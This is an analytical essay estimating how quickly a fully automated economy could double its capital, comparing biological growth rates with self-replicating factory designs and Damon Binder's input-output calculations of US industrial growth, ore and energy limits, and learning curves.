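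In the same table, the number of factories grows much faster if new machines start work sooner, just as animal populations grow faster if animals breed earlier. If each factory builds a complete copy before the copy does anything, there are 512 factories after ten working years. If every machine helps to build others as soon as it is ready, there are 12,367. The second case is continuous growth at a rate of 1 per working year, which gives a doubling time of 0.69 working years.

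A design can achieve closure only if its list of parts stops growing. Making a part may require a new tool, which has parts of its own. If each part on the list adds m new ones on average, a design that starts with 1,000 parts ends with 1,000/(1 − m). That is 2,000 parts if m is 0.5 and 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. The NASA team saw no reason in principle why the list should never end, but wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown". The extraction ratios show only that the soil contains the right elements, and a factory also needs machines that can make every part.

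Freitas and Zachary thought it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% closure and import the rest from Earth. This would help a small factory much more than a large one. After ten working years of simple doubling, the lunar factories would produce 51,200 tonnes a year. If 5% of that came from Earth, they would need 2,560 tonnes of imports a year, or about a hundred Apollo payloads by the team's conversion. If the imported share stays the same, factories can't grow faster than the supply of imports for long.

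*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes a simpler design with the same problem. The factory would make almost all its own parts but get its most complicated machinery from Earth. Astronauts would run it on Mars or Mercury, and their number would have to grow along with the factory.

Davidson and Hadshar's array of factories largely avoids the closure objection, since the world economy already copies itself with human help. But we can't infer from an organism's breeding rate how long it would take to build the slowest essential part of such an array, perhaps a chip plant.

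### Making something other than copies

A fly population turns food into more flies, but an economy that produced only more robots would be of no use to people, who want houses, medicines and electricity.

Cells show that one machine can follow many different instructions. A ribosome can build nearly any protein whose sequence it receives, and drug companies have used *E. coli* to make human insulin since the early 1980s. Von Neumann imagined a more general machine that could build anything its parts allow from a description, including a copy of itself if given its own description. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) applies his model to growing bacteria.

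Making other products uses capacity that could have gone into growth. If *E. coli* cut the share of its effort that goes into ribosomes from 20% to 10% so that it could make insulin, its doubling time would rise from about 21 to 42 minutes. A factory can reduce this conflict by growing first and producing later. The NASA team proposed this, and Davidson and Hadshar suggest that tiny machines might multiply by instinct, then stop and build more complex ones. They concede that flies could not take orders from an AI, because there is no code for programming a fly's brain.

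The best reply to the worry that self-copying machines would be useless is that an industrial system has to be versatile just to copy itself. If it can reproduce its own steelworks, chip plants and power stations, it can already make most of what people want. This largely answers the worry, but it also means that the machines would have to copy far more kinds of equipment than a fly does, and no organism shows how quickly that can happen.

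### Small machines and large products

Davidson and Hadshar expect very small machines to multiply fastest, as bacteria do. Small machines can build large things, as cells build whales, but a large body grows more slowly than its cells can divide. An adult human has roughly 30 trillion cells, about 45 doublings from a fertilised egg. At one doubling a day, a person would be fully grown in a month and a half. Growing up takes years because cells in a body have to share a blood supply, keep existing tissue alive, and form organs in the right order and place.

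Another argument on the forum was that tiny machines would lose much of their advantage once there were many of them. A single cell in water can take in material and shed heat through its whole surface. If billions of tiny machines are heaped together, the ones in the middle can exchange heat and material only through their neighbours, so the heap behaves like one large object. Spreading the machines out in a thin layer would help, but large machines can be spread out too.

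Machines need not grow as slowly as large animals either. Scaling up from the rat by the quarter-power rule, an animal as heavy as NASA's proposed 100-tonne seed factory would take about three years to double its numbers, and real large mammals take several times longer than the rule predicts. But by the usual formula, a resting animal of that weight would use only about 20 kilowatts, while the factory would use 1.7 megawatts, nearly 90 times as much. A factory can spread solar panels over the ground and run cables to each machine, instead of supplying everything through one set of lungs and blood vessels. If large animals grow slowly because their energy is limited, machines can partly escape the trend.

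They may not be able to avoid it by shrinking, at least with familiar technology. The team found that many of its subsystems were already close to the smallest practical size. A bench-top version of its acid-leaching plant, for example, would weigh about a tonne. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a similar recent proposal, describes a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it copies itself.

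### Evolved and engineered designs

Many species multiply more slowly than their bodies would allow, because crowded habitats often favor slow breeding. Engineers can also use things that no animal has, such as furnaces, wheels and power lines, and can copy software instead of raising young. Solar panels convert about a fifth of the sunlight they receive into electricity, while crops typically store 1 or 2% of the sunlight that falls on them over a season.

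Bacteria give less reason to expect large improvements. They have been under strong pressure to grow fast when food is plentiful, and *E. coli* doubles within a factor of five of the time its ribosomes would need just to copy their own protein. Growing much faster would require different machinery. Organisms also repair themselves, work at ordinary temperatures, and have been tested by billions of years of evolution. Their growth rates are a poor upper limit for machines because evolution selects for different traits than engineers would, but that doesn't guarantee that engineers can match them.

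### The proposal to turn insects into robots

A reader of the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* proposed that AI systems design the DNA of an insect-like creature that breeds as fast as a fruit fly. Once there were enough of them, the creatures would come together and rebuild their cells into large working bodies through something like metamorphosis. These bodies would then construct ordinary mines, factories and robots.

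The reader started with 1,000 creatures of 1 milligram each and aimed for 10 billion bodies of 100 kilograms each. Total mass must therefore grow by a factor of 10^15, or 50 doublings, which takes 100 days at two days per doubling. At the rates biologists have measured for real fruit flies, the same growth would take 115 to 205 days. Turning the creatures into large bodies would take some weeks more.

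Davidson doubted that metamorphosis could do this, since it changes one organism and doesn't merge millions. He also noted that larger and more sophisticated organisms take longer to reproduce, and he saw no clear way around this. He asked how the creatures would adapt to what the economy needed or take instructions from an AI. But he granted some chance that industry would skip the robot stage and go straight to nanotechnology or advanced small-scale biotechnology.

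His point about size is weaker here than it looks, because only the small creatures would reproduce, not the large bodies they would merge into. Such a merger has a natural precedent. When food runs out, up to about 100,000 single-celled slime mould amoebae crawl together and form one body with a stalk and spores. However, that body is only a few millimetres tall and has no muscles, nerves or brain.

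A second reader made what is probably the stronger objection, that designing one body that works is much harder than producing a billion tonnes of biomass. The world already produces about that much rice straw a year, but some faults in a design would appear only after the body had been alive for weeks or months. The proposer replied that accurate simulations could find such faults sooner, and thought that developing those simulations might take the equivalent of 100 to 200 years of human research. Breeding speed would then have little effect on when the plan could begin. Feeding the bodies would also be difficult, since 10 billion of that weight would need about as much food at rest as humankind eats now.

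### Building a cell from parts

Biochemists who want to make a self-reproducing cell face the closure problem on a tiny scale, with working examples to study. Many start with the PURE system, a mixture of purified components that makes proteins from DNA in a test tube. According to *Autonomous Biogenesis of Early and Late Assembly Intermediates*, the mixture contains *E. coli* ribosomes, an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, ten proteins that help the ribosomes work, and 20 enzymes that attach amino acids to transfer RNAs, the molecules that carry them to the ribosome. To copy itself, the system would have to make all these large molecules, even if experimenters kept supplying the small ones.

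Researchers have managed this for many of the pieces separately. *Continuous in situ synthesis of a complete set of tRNAs*, from 2025, reports a system that kept making proteins with transfer RNAs it produced itself, but describes continuous renewal of all 36 non-ribosomal proteins as still out of reach. In *PURE makes PURE*, biochemists rebuilt the system from proteins it had made. Energy supply is another problem. In *ATP Regeneration from Pyruvate in the PURE System* (2025), Yadav, Perkins and colleagues added enzymes that recharge ATP, the molecule that powers protein production, and raised the yield of a test protein by 78%, to 233 micrograms per millilitre. A living *E. coli* cell contains nearly a thousand times as much protein in the same volume.

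Ribosomes are the hardest part to copy. *A self-replicating artificial module-genome that generates bacterial chromosome replication system in vitro* describes DNA that carries the genes for its own copying machinery, but says that getting ribosomes to reproduce themselves "remains challenging". The larger half of a ribosome alone has 35 components, and in an ordinary test tube the system makes so little of each in an hour that they are too dilute to assemble.

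A 2025 review, *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith II*, considers a minimal cell built from parts a realistic goal, but the progress it highlights is partial self-renewal lasting more than 24 hours. A living bacterium can copy all of itself in 20 minutes. Biochemists have been able to take such bacteria apart for decades, so having a working example of fast copying is evidently not enough to know how to build one. AI might shorten the work greatly, but the bacterium's doubling time is no guide to how long it will take.

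### Which uses of the anchor survive

Biological growth rates still prove that fast copying is physically possible. Duckweed is a counterexample to the objection about food, and the objections about size and evolutionary history don't change the fact that some organisms double in days. But the proof covers only copying, because organisms make a narrow range of things. Closure and raw materials limit it further, to systems that draw on air, water and dissolved minerals, or on other organisms.

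Closure and raw materials are reasons to expect industry to grow more slowly than flies, but none of the differences between organisms and machines makes the fly's growth rate an upper limit for industry.

Biological growth rates are least useful for forecasting. The doubling time of a factory that starts from ore and needs thousands of kinds of parts depends on its energy use, construction times and slowest supplier, none of which can be estimated from animals. Biological rates will become more relevant if machines come to build themselves from carbon and water at a very small scale, as organisms do. For the first years of full automation, the better evidence is how long existing factories and power plants take to produce their own equivalent.

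## How fast an automated economy could copy itself with today's technology

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that automated industry would take about a year to double for the first time. They base this on two rough calculations, one using the cost and output of American factories and the other using the price of a humanoid robot.

### What factories and robots earn

According to *The Industrial Explosion*, US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 to produce $2.6 trillion of value added, which is its sales minus what it bought from other industries. (The note prints billions, but manufacturing is about a tenth of an economy that produced some $26 trillion that year. Its summary table also has the ratio upside down.) Dividing capital by yearly value added gives the payback time, the time a piece of capital needs to produce output equal to what it took to build it:

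5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar read this as a doubling time of about two years. Doubling would take that long if all the new capital stood idle until the last piece was ready. If each new machine starts work at once and helps build the rest, capital grows at 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 a year and doubles in 0.693/0.48 = 1.4 years. This assumes that owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, growth falls to 0.38 a year and doubling takes 1.8 years.

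They then adjust the two-year estimate in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they think this matters little because ambitious builders have done it faster. Wages make up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, and robots will cost something too, but they expect running factories day and night to more than make up for this. Finally, they suggest that AI management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They estimate a final doubling time of roughly a year or less, and the reduction from two years to one depends mostly on their judgement about AI management.

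For the robot calculation, Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoid robots that can do any physical task a person can. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and AI control could make it twice as productive per hour, so it would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

They don't accept five months as a doubling time, because a robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If the owners spread a factory's cost over ten years of production, the price of each year's robots includes a tenth of it. For the number of robots to double in one year, the price of that year's robots must cover a whole new factory, so the factory cost included in the price rises tenfold. With a two-year doubling time, it rises fivefold.

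Suppose the factory accounts for $20,000 of the $100,000. A robot then costs $280,000 if numbers double in one year and $180,000 if they double in two. It earns $240,000 in one year and $480,000 in two, so it could earn back its cost with a doubling time of about 13 months. Rushing construction also adds to the cost, since doubling every five months would mean finishing factories in weeks instead of the usual one to two years.

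With these corrections, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of one or two years. If half of a robot's present cost is human thinking that AI could do almost for free, they halve that estimate and again get about a year or less. They trust this calculation less than the one for factories. In their appendix, they conclude more cautiously than in the main text, giving doubling times of "a few years, rather than months or decades". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while the stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

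Both calculations leave out most of the supply chain. Factories buy electricity, ore and transport from industries that would also have to double, and a power company needs far more capital per dollar of sales than a car plant does.

### When every industry has to grow together

Von Neumann, who imagined a machine that copies itself from spare parts, also studied how fast a whole economy can grow. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which all parts of an economy can grow together if its owners reinvest all output. Economists have long looked for practical ways to calculate it, for example in *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model* (Hamburger, Thompson and Weil, 1966).

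A made-up economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. One industry makes machines and the other supplies energy. To expand, each must install machines and use energy for construction. For simplicity, nothing wears out and running the industries uses up no inputs.

| To add $1 a year of output in | Machines needed | Energy needed |
|---|---|---|
| The machine industry | $0.50 | $0.40 |
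| The energy industry | $0.80 | $0.60 |

These needs are measured in years, because each is a dollar amount divided by dollars per year. For example, the machine industry needs machines worth half a year of its own output.

Let M be the yearly output of machines and E the yearly output of energy, and let both grow at rate g. If the economy uses everything it makes for expansion, then

M = g × (0.5M + 0.8E)

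E = g × (0.4M + 0.6E)

The only mix that satisfies both equations is $77 of energy for every $100 of machines. With that mix, each amount in brackets is 1.12 times the output on the left. This number is the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the table multiplies a mix of goods without changing its proportions. Here it is the payback time of the whole system in years. The economy therefore grows at a rate of 1/1.12 = 0.89 a year and doubles in about nine months.

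With any other mix, some input runs short. If the economy made $100 of each good and kept those proportions, it would need $130 of machines for every $100 of growth in each industry. Machines would limit growth to 0.77 a year, and nearly a quarter of the energy would go to waste.

Improving just one industry has a limited effect on growth. If engineers halved everything the machine industry needs to expand, growth would rise by only 30%, from 0.89 to 1.16 a year, because the energy industry would still need as much as before.

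Biologists can calculate the growth of an animal population in the same way. They replace industries with age groups, and capital needs with each group's birth and survival rates. The largest eigenvalue gives the population's growth in each time step, and its eigenvector gives the stable proportions of young and old.

### Binder's calculation for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, does this for the American economy. Binder trained as a physicist and works at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Davidson and Hadshar credit him and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting their factory calculation, so his study refines theirs rather than independently confirming it.

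Binder uses official input-output tables for 2017, which show what each of 398 industries buys from every other industry to make its product. He combines them with figures for each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast these wear out. For every product, output must then cover three uses:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital in use

The two-industry example had only the last of these. Binder counts about $27 trillion of private capital and adds $7 trillion for roads, water systems and public power companies. He solves for the largest growth rate, g, at which all 398 industries can grow together.

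How fast an automated economy could copy itself depends on how many hours its equipment runs. Binder considers four levels of operation: today's level, full production within plants' existing shifts, the "emergency" output that manufacturers say they could reach by running day and night with normal stops for maintenance, and an upper limit at which nothing ever stops. He thinks a robot economy would fall between the last two.

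| Use of equipment | Growth per year, free labour | Growth per year, central costs | Growth per year, tenfold costs | Doubling time, central costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| Full production in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| All 168 hours of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

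Binder assumes that machines wear out at the same yearly rate no matter how much they are used. If wear rose in proportion to use, the emergency rate would fall by about 0.025 and the round-the-clock limit by about 0.09.

The central case, 0.788 a year before rounding, includes the cost of replacing people. Binder prices a mass-produced robot body at $30,000. Working almost around the clock at $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Each robot, and each AI that replaces an office worker, also needs a share of a data centre. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its building, cooling and power supply. Under Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which Binder uses, one server replaces about 130 people, since people work only about 2,000 hours a year. At $70,000 a year per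 worker, the server pays for itself in about two and a half weeks, though Binder's figure is about one week.

Robots and servers cost so little relative to the work they do that making them free would raise the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85 per year. The price of a robot or chip is therefore a poor guide to how fast an economy can grow. A robot may pay for itself in six weeks, but the economy takes ten months to double because buildings, machinery and power stations take much longer to earn back their cost.

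Costs would matter more if AI needed far more computing. With robots ten times as expensive and ten times the computing per worker, growth falls to 0.46. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed spans a factor of 10,000, so AI could need perhaps a hundred times the central estimate. By Binder's figures, a server rents for about $140,000 a year, or $1,100 for each worker it replaces. With a hundred times the computing, the rent would be $108,000 per worker, more than the $70,000 wage. Full automation would not be profitable until chips became cheaper or software more efficient.

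In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction and machinery make up 37% of output, compared with about 6% in the US today, and the share of basic metals is eleven times as large. Robot makers account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. Most of this economy's output is equipment for its own expansion, so it can double without doubling the supply of meals, haircuts and medicines.

The result seems to hold in other rich countries too. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables of 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he distrusts, rates ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and averaged 0.54. The US rate was also 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed tables, so the coarser tables probably understate growth slightly.

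### Poorer ores and the end of cheap oil

Miners take the best deposits first, so rapid growth would push them into poorer ones. Binder estimates the effect for each metal by assuming that a mine needs twice the capital per tonne when the ore contains half as much metal.

Copper is the most important case. Ore mined today contains about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining roughly as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that ore grades would then fall to 0.37% and capital per tonne would rise to 1.4 times today's level. In an economy ten times today's size, grades would fall to about 0.15% and capital per tonne would rise to 3.3 times today's level.

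In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary silicate minerals instead of forming grains of their own, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Before ores get that poor, aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though motors and cables would be somewhat bulkier. Aluminium is abundant, and so is iron, which matters most to an economy full of buildings and machines. Binder concludes that poorer metal ores would reduce growth by only about 0.02 a year over the first few doublings.

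Oil is a harder limit. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of past extraction went into building the capital that exists today. Building as much again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way. An economy five times today's size would need more oil than remains. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

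An automated economy would therefore have to switch to other energy sources within its first few doublings. Binder recalculated the growth rate assuming that the whole electricity grid ran on a single source and that electricity replaced fuel throughout industry. The rates below are for emergency use of equipment and central labour costs.

| Energy supply | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
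| Fossil fuels, as today | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Solar without storage, projected 2030 costs | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear, projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Solar panels alone can't run a factory at night, and four hours of storage doesn't last until morning, so the solar figures are optimistic for an economy that depends on running its equipment day and night. Binder returns to energy supply in a fourth part of the series.

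### The time it takes to build things

The calculation so far treats new capital as productive as soon as it exists, but steel can sit in a half-built factory for a year. At today's interest rates that delay costs little, but in an economy that doubles every ten months, the same steel could have helped to double output in the meantime.

In Part 3 of his series, Binder explains the effect with a one-industry economy. If capital would grow at rate a without delay, and each new piece starts work only after a certain lag, then the growth rate satisfies

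g = a × e^(−g × lag)

This is the Euler–Lotka equation again, for an organism that starts breeding at an age equal to the lag and then has *a* offspring per year forever. As with flies and worms, an early start matters more than high output. With a lag of one year, raising *a* from 1 to 10 makes capital ten times as productive but only triples the growth rate, from 0.57 to 1.75 per year.

Most factories take one to two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could finish structures in three to six months. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually. For 398 industries, delays of six months for structures and about five weeks for equipment lower growth from 0.79 to 0.66. With a two-year delay for structures, growth would be 0.48.

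Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.59 a year for emergency use of equipment and 0.95 a year if equipment runs nonstop, after accounting for poorer ores, more expensive energy and slightly shorter equipment delays. These rates give doubling times of 1.2 years and nine months, before subtracting anything for consumption.

The figure of 0.59 looks too high because it seems to allow too little for energy. To account for both poorer ores and the move away from fossil fuels, Binder doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel extraction, which lowers growth to 0.70 before delays. His own calculations for nuclear power and battery-backed solar give 0.50 and 0.45, also before delays. Applying the same average delay of about 0.29 years lowers these to roughly 0.44 and 0.40, or doubling times of 1.6 and 1.7 years. Norway rats double in 46 days, so this economy would take about ten times as long,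 or somewhat more.

### Getting there from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few steelworks. Part 2 of Binder's series covers how long it would take to change that.

He begins with a simple model in which investors put a share f of national output into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If the economy holds capital worth k years of output, the new sector matches the old economy after

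time = ln(1 + g × k / f) / g

With g at 0.6, k at 3 and f at 13%, roughly the share of US output that now goes into physical capital, this takes 4.5 years. With f at only 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. (Binder reports about five and twelve.) Reducing f by a factor of 130 adds only eight years because the sector has to double only about seven more times.

His main model covers 71 industries. A planner decides which industries to expand, limited by what existing plants can produce and by the need to keep everyone's consumption at today's level. The model tracks energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything needs energy and power stations are slow to expand.

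| Scenario, without construction delays | Energy output doubles after | Reaches four times after | Reaches eight times after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment used as today | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Emergency use of equipment | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Machinery and basic metals double within months, because the US makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Energy grows more slowly because it is already a large industry and each addition needs a lot of capital. Converting existing buildings saves a few months at most, because most of them are homes, shops and hospitals that people still use, and houses are of little use for building factories.

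Under emergency use, energy production first doubles in 2.4 years, or in about four years with realistic construction delays. If people also save only half of output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3, so average growth is 16% a year and then 30%. Even with complete automation from the first day, energy production would therefore grow at less than the usual threshold for explosive growth for about four years.

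The supply of robots doesn't limit the transition in Binder's model, which has more than 20 million of them by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. For comparison, he cites a 2025 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that production could plausibly reach 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply.

Binder notes that real growth could be slower, because investors may take time to redirect their money and the first automated building sites may be slow while the machines learn the work. It could also be faster if industry has already shifted towards robots and power stations by the time full automation arrives. But his planner knows from the start which industries to expand and by how much, which no government or market does. For that reason alone, four years is better read as close to the shortest possible time than as a middle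 estimate.

### Why older methods would allow faster growth

Robots could do some jobs differently from how people do them now. Firms chose today's methods when workers were expensive and interest rates were low, so these methods use a lot of durable equipment and few workers. Binder asks how fast the economy could grow if firms chose again from existing or historical methods.

He first removes what exists only for human workers, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. With construction delays as short as the best builders have shown to be possible, growth is then 0.88 a year. He considers three further changes:

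- AI could bring average plants closer to the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder thinks AI could close about a third of the gap.
- Firms could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so nearly all the machine's work comes when it is a negligible part of the whole.
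- Firms could use more labour and less equipment, since robots and computing would cost about 8% of a human wage.

Together these changes raise growth to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year. The estimate for cheaper machines is weak because, as Binder explains, the limits on how far each type of equipment could change are guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and aren't based on measurements.

US input-output tables go back to 1947, and Binder calculated the free-labour growth rate for several years since then. The rate has more than halved. Over those seventy years, manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed for each unit of output. A steel mill with many workers and little machinery was expensive to run in 2017, but if robots did the work, it would be the better choice because it would earn back its capital sooner.

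Binder therefore uses an optimising program to choose the cheapest method for each product from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. He allows this choice for only 97 of the 398 industries, because many products have changed too much to compare. A plant that uses 1972 methods must also use buildings and legal services as in 1972, but robots and computers always come from 2017.

Binder calculates a growth rate of 1.12 a year when he includes only goods he can compare by weight or energy content, such as tonnes of metal, and leaves out what exists for human workers. The rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84 when he includes all 97 industries and assumes better management and cheaper machines. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, at which the economy would double every four to eight months.

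The lower end of that range has much better support, because it compares like with like and needs no guesses about machine design. But even for the lower end, Binder has not repeated the calculations for scarce ore and fuel. This could matter because older methods use different materials and fuels, and electrifying the economy lowered growth by more than a third in his main calculation. Still, the historical tables are strong evidence that today's methods are not the fastest-growing ones available, even without new inventions.

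### Whether chip plants could keep up

Some readers of the forum version doubted that chip production could double every year. One argued that making the most advanced chips is so complex and slow that even enormous spending might not speed it up enough. The reader thought the shortage might come after several doublings rather than at the first. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives some support to this worry. It predicts that chip production will be the last part of AI development to be automated and the slowest to respond, because new chip plants take a long time to build.

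Binder replied that he was calculating how fast an economy could grow if its industries were already in the best proportions for growth. In such an economy, chips are a small part of all capital, even if they cost much more than he assumes, and a larger chip industry could make up for long delivery times. He admitted that he had not looked into chips in detail and might have missed a shortage within a larger industry. Another reader suggested that advanced lithography, the printing of the finest circuits, might be hard to expand quickly, while production of older kinds of chips would be much easier to expand.

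Binder's reply works for cost but less well for time, because a part can be a tiny share of spending and still stop production if nobody can make more of it. His data could also hide such a bottleneck. The tables distinguish 398 industries by what they buy, but capital figures exist for only about 70, so a chip plant is assigned the same capital per dollar of sales as the rest of the electronics industry. Part 3 does add a 90-day production cycle for advanced chips and extra time to bring new plants into service.

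How much this matters depends on how many chips an automated worker needs. At Binder's central estimate, replacing 160 million workers, about the size of the US workforce, would take 1.2 million servers with about ten million AI chips in total. If each worker needed a hundred times as much computing, it would take a billion chips, and the readers would very probably be right.

### What the method assumes away

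Binder assumes full automation, with the research complete and the robots ready to be manufactured. He notes that his growth rates mainly require automating mining, manufacturing, construction and power supply, not every job. That makes the condition easier to meet, but his calculation doesn't include a probability of meeting it. His August 2026 summary for general readers is titled *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AGI means AI that can do the work people do), but the calculation supports "could" better than "will". A forum user who shared Fin Moorhouse's 2026 podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, similarly wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

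The equations also assume that doubling every input doubles output. They therefore leave out shortages of good sites, cooling water or building permits, as well as savings from larger scale. They also assume no new technology, which is the main reason Binder regards his first estimate as conservative.

Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, which means assuming that American industry could make every imported part with the methods and equipment it uses for the nearest American equivalent. Some parts may currently have no such equivalent.

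Capital in these tables means buildings and equipment at their current value after wear, excluding software, research and land. A press that has lost half its value may still run at full speed, so an economy made up mostly of new machines would have to pay full price for the same capacity. If all the $5.4 trillion of capital in Davidson and Hadshar's factory calculation had lost half its value but none of its capacity, building that capacity new would cost $10.8 trillion, and the doubling time before accounting for wear would be 2.9 years instead of 1.4. The real difference is probably smaller, because old machines break down more often and newer capital needs less replacement.

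## What would take the doubling time from a year to weeks

An economy that doubles every year grows about eight times more slowly than a population of rats and about 150 times more slowly than a population of fruit flies. Binder's input-output calculations can't show how to close that gap, because they use only methods that factories use now or used in the past. Going faster requires better technology. Davidson and Hadshar use the cost history of other industries to estimate how quickly technology would improve. Binder starts from physics and asks how fast an energy system could reproduce if engineers designed it to do so.

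### Learning curves

If a factory and everything in it cost half as much to build but the factory produces as much as before, it can pay for a copy of itself in half the time. Halving costs therefore doubles the growth rate. *The Industrial Explosion* lists how much production has had to grow in various sectors before costs halved.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve cost |
|---|---|
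| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |

Davidson and Hadshar treat chips as an outlier and conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If b is the number of doublings required, and the stock of machines at first doubles in a year, then

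growth rate = 0.693 × (stock / starting stock)^(1/b)

The next table shows what this implies if the rule holds for all the capital in the economy.

| b | Growth in the stock before it doubles as fast as rats | Time until then | Time until it doubles as fast as flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8-fold | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 | About 500-fold | 3.8 years | 4.3 years |
| 5 | About 30,000-fold | 6.3 years | 7.2 years |

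Most of the time passes in the first few doublings. If b is 3, reaching the rat's growth rate takes almost four years, and reaching the fly's takes another six months. But the stock would have to grow about 6,000-fold in those six months, and the Earth would run out of room before it grew that much.

The evidence for b is poor. The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data, and Davidson and Hadshar write that they have no trustworthy figures for robots. The entries for chips, agriculture and the whole economy come from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on how much productivity rises with research effort, which can grow independently of production.

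Even the good cost data come from industries that grew slowly compared with the growth considered here. Suppose an industry's production grew by 10% a year while its costs halved every 21 years. Production doubled three times in those 21 years, so b appears to be 3. But costs may have fallen because of 21 years of progress in materials, computers and science generally, and would have fallen just as far if production had grown more slowly. Because growth was steady, both explanations fit the data equally well. If production caused the fall, an economy that doubles every year will halve its costs in three years, but if the passage of time did, halving them will still take 21.

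Construction time also limits growth. In Binder's calculations, new capital waits about 0.29 years on average before it starts work. If that delay stayed the same, capital would have to become about 32 times as productive, not eight times, to speed up growth from one doubling a year to the rat's rate, and more than a million times as productive for the economy to double every week. Construction times therefore have to fall along with costs, and learning curves for cost don't show whether they will.

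Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that some other type of capital, such as factories or infrastructure, may have a less favourable learning curve than robots and hold back the rest. This seems likely, because people have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots but have been making steel and power stations for more than a century. Robot production can double many times before it is large, but steel production is already large. Cheaper robots alone would not help much, since even free ones would speed up Binder's economy only slightly.

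One reader of the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggested that smarter learners should have steeper learning curves, so a superintelligence would need fewer doublings of cumulative production than human engineers to halve a cost. That is reasonable, but the improvement would then come more from research than from production experience, so the relevant evidence is how research responds to added effort.

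### When automated research outruns diminishing returns

Economists usually find that each advance in technology takes more research than the last. With human researchers, technology can then keep improving at a steady rate only if their number keeps growing. Once research is automated, better technology and higher output make it possible to run more machine researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives how strong this feedback must be for growth to accelerate, using a model with several research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in the others.

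A simpler version with one sector shows how such a condition works. As in the textbook case, let output be proportional to technology times capital to the power one-third times labour to the power two-thirds. Machines then take over a share f of the tasks in both production and research, and b is now the number of times research effort must double before technology doubles. Doubling the number of machines has two effects:

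- In production, it multiplies output by 2 to the power (1/3 + 2f/3).
- In research, it multiplies effort by 2 to the power f, which eventually multiplies technology by 2 to the power f/b.

Twice as many machines eventually produce more than twice as much output if

1/3 + 2f/3 + f/b > 1

Machines would have to do more than two-thirds of all tasks if b is 3, the value for the whole economy, but 12% would be enough if b is 0.2, the value for chips. Under full automation, f equals 1 and the left side is 1 + 1/b, which is greater than 1 for any value of b. The growth rate then doubles each time the stock of machines has doubled b times. This is the same as Davidson and Hadshar's rule, with research in place of experience.

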